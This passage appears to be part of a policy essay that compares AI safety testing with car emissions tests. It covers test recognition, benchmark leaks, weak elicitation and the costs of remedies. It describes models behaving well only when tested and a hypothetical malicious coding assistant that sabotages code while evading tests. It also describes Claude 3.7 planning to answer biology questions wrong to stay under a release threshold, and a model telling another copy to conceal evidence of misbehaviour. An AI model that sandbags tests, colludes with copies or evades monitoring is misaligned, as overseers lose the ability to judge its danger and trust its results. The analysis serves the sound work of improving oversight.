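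The published figures on how often models recognise tests don't suggest a distortion as large as the 20 points in the example. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in real use, it would have to recognise 80 percent of the tests to turn a real rate of 25 percent into a measured 5. With recognition at 16 percent, as in the destructive-coding test, a measured rate of 5 percent would correspond to a real one of about 6. The published figures may be too low for tests of deception, though, since these often involve contrived stories that are easier to recognise, and the method for reading internal signs may miss some cases of recognition.

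The developer has to run the same tasks in a setting as close as possible to ordinary use and compare the rates in the two settings, because more runs of the same test can't solve the problem. For some tasks no such setting exists, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would then treat the developer's claim as undetermined.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a safety argument can depend on whether the AI recognises tests. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is malicious. If a malicious assistant put a security flaw into 1 percent of its programs at random, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so a clean record would reduce the odds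 of malice to less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious assistant that recognises every test can pass them all. The company then learns nothing from the clean record, and the assistant can sabotage all 10,000 programs.

If the assistant can't distinguish a test from real work, it does the most damage by sabotaging about one program in 1,000. It then passes all the tests 37 percent of the time, and after release it produces about 10 flawed programs. A clean record still leaves a 27 percent chance that the assistant is malicious, but the company has reduced the expected number of flaws from 10,000 to about 10. This assumes that the assistant wants only to plant as many flaws as it can and that nobody checks its work after release.

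### When a low score is good news

A carmaker always wants a lower CO2 figure. An AI developer wants high scores on tests of ability, which help it sell the model, but low scores on tests of danger, because high ones bring safeguards, delays and outside scrutiny. The same skill often raises both scores, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the software's owner and to an attacker. The same fault in a test can therefore help a developer when the test measures ability and hurt it when the test measures danger.

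| Fault in the test | Effect on the score | Does the developer gain on a test of ability? | Does it gain on a test of danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Too high | Yes | No |
| Tasks that reject correct answers | Too low | No | Yes |
| Poor harness or too few attempts | Too low | No | Yes |
| Cheating that counts as success | Too high | Yes | No |

Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is. In one possible example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis from an Italian website, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a hacking benchmark and 39 percent on a version rebuilt without past vulnerabilities. The new version may just be harder, and a regulator shouldn't rely on these scores without confirmation. But a developer whose model looks too dangerous because of leaked questions has a good reason to look for the leak and report it.

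Weak elicitation is more worrying because it hides danger and the developer has no commercial reason to correct it. After a low score on ARC-AGI-3, a well-known test of ability, OpenAI investigated and found two settings that tripled the result. If Sol had scored 13.3 percent on a test of designing weapons, a developer that wanted to release the model might not have investigated. Governor Barr expects something similar from banks. He thinks they will complain only about the models that overstate their losses.

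The model may have the same incentive as its developer. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, which had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It planned to answer some questions wrong to stay below the 50 percent threshold. It then suspected that the test was about honesty and submitted the correct answers.

Some developers have an incentive to find dangerous capabilities in their models. A company that sells security tools may advertise a high hacking score, and a developer with a reputation for caution may lose more from a missed danger than from a delayed launch. A regulator would still be unwise to let the developer alone decide when the testing for dangers has been thorough enough.

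### How far the comparison with cars goes

Fixed tests for AI share several problems with fixed tests for cars. Firms prepare for conditions they know in advance, a standard procedure can be repeatable without being realistic, and a published figure can depend on settings that few buyers have heard of. The remedy that worked for diesel engines was to measure them in conditions they couldn't distinguish from ordinary use, and Kovařík's example supports doing the same for AI.

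Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised a test, but an AI model can acquire the same ability as a side effect of training. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, so they measured the rate in test episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. A law against defeat devices would be hard to apply to such a case, because nobody designed the behaviour and no particular line of code produces it.

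Regulators also have no instrument like the fuel meter for AI. The real-world gap for cars is a simple percentage because fuel use is measured in litres and kilometres both in the laboratory and on the road. Nobody has a comparable unit for deception or help with weapons. Evaluators can test a car in traffic, but they can't give a model the chance to attack a real hospital's network to see whether it would.

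AI testers have some advantages over car testers. They can run identical copies of a model thousands of times and put last year's model through this year's test. They can also interfere with a model's ability to notice a test, as OpenAI and Apollo did by suppressing models' reasoning about being tested. The equivalent for Volkswagen would have been to disconnect the steering-wheel sensor, which helped its cars detect emissions tests, and then measure the exhaust.

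### What the remedies cost

Held-out questions prevent leaks if the developer doesn't keep them after the first run. Somebody has to pay specialists to write them, which OpenAI calls "resource-intensive", and the firm being tested may be the one paying. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions, owns them, and could see all but 50. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations didn't disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

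Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Most of FrontierMath is private, and errors affected 42 percent of the benchmark before Epoch's update. Small secret sets give imprecise scores. For example, a score of 55 percent on 20 held-out problems has a margin of error of about 22 points. A model can recognise even an unfamiliar question as a test question, so held-out items do little to stop it behaving differently when tested.

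Renewing a test deals with saturation, and Epoch has moved on to problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open mathematical problems and had a computer program check the proofs, so there is no answer key to leak. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent). The method works only where a machine can check the answers, and a problem is spoiled as soon as someone publishes a solution.

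A regulator also can't directly compare results from a new test with earlier ones, so it can't tell whether models became more dangerous between 2026 and 2027 if the test changed in between. Carmakers had the same difficulty in 2018, and researchers solved it by comparing cars that had official values under both procedures. This would be easier for AI, because testers could run older models on the new suite if developers keep them available.

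Testers could give every model the same tasks with the same harness, then add tools and attempts suited to each model. This would give regulators both kinds of figure that ARC Prize publishes. For danger tests, the regulator could use whichever result shows the model to be more dangerous, much as the Basel floor limits how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement. Developers have little reason to work hard on the tailored part, so outside evaluators would have to do it.

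This would be expensive. ARC Prize's two runs of Astra at maximum effort cost about $43,000. A suite of 20 such tests would cost nearly $870,000 per model, so the US government's civilian testing centre could test about 11 models a year if it spent its whole $10 million budget on them. Tailored results can also mislead the public, as the comparison of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent did.

Monitoring after release is the only one of these remedies that measures ordinary use directly. If a model misbehaved in 25 percent of ordinary conversations, a reviewer who read 10 at random and could recognise the behaviour would have a 94 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it misbehaved in one conversation in 1,000, the reviewer would need to read about 3,000 for a similar chance. But users may object to strangers reading their conversations, developers can't monitor models that people run on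 their own computers, and some harm will happen before anyone notices it.

Developers can reduce this last problem by monitoring the model while only their own staff use it. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6 Sol and told METR about the incidents it found, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that tests before release can't rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

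OpenAI voluntarily gave METR some of that access. It also had the right to review METR's post before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. European regulators have a firmer basis for checking cars, because the law requires manufacturers to fit the meters and hand over the readings.
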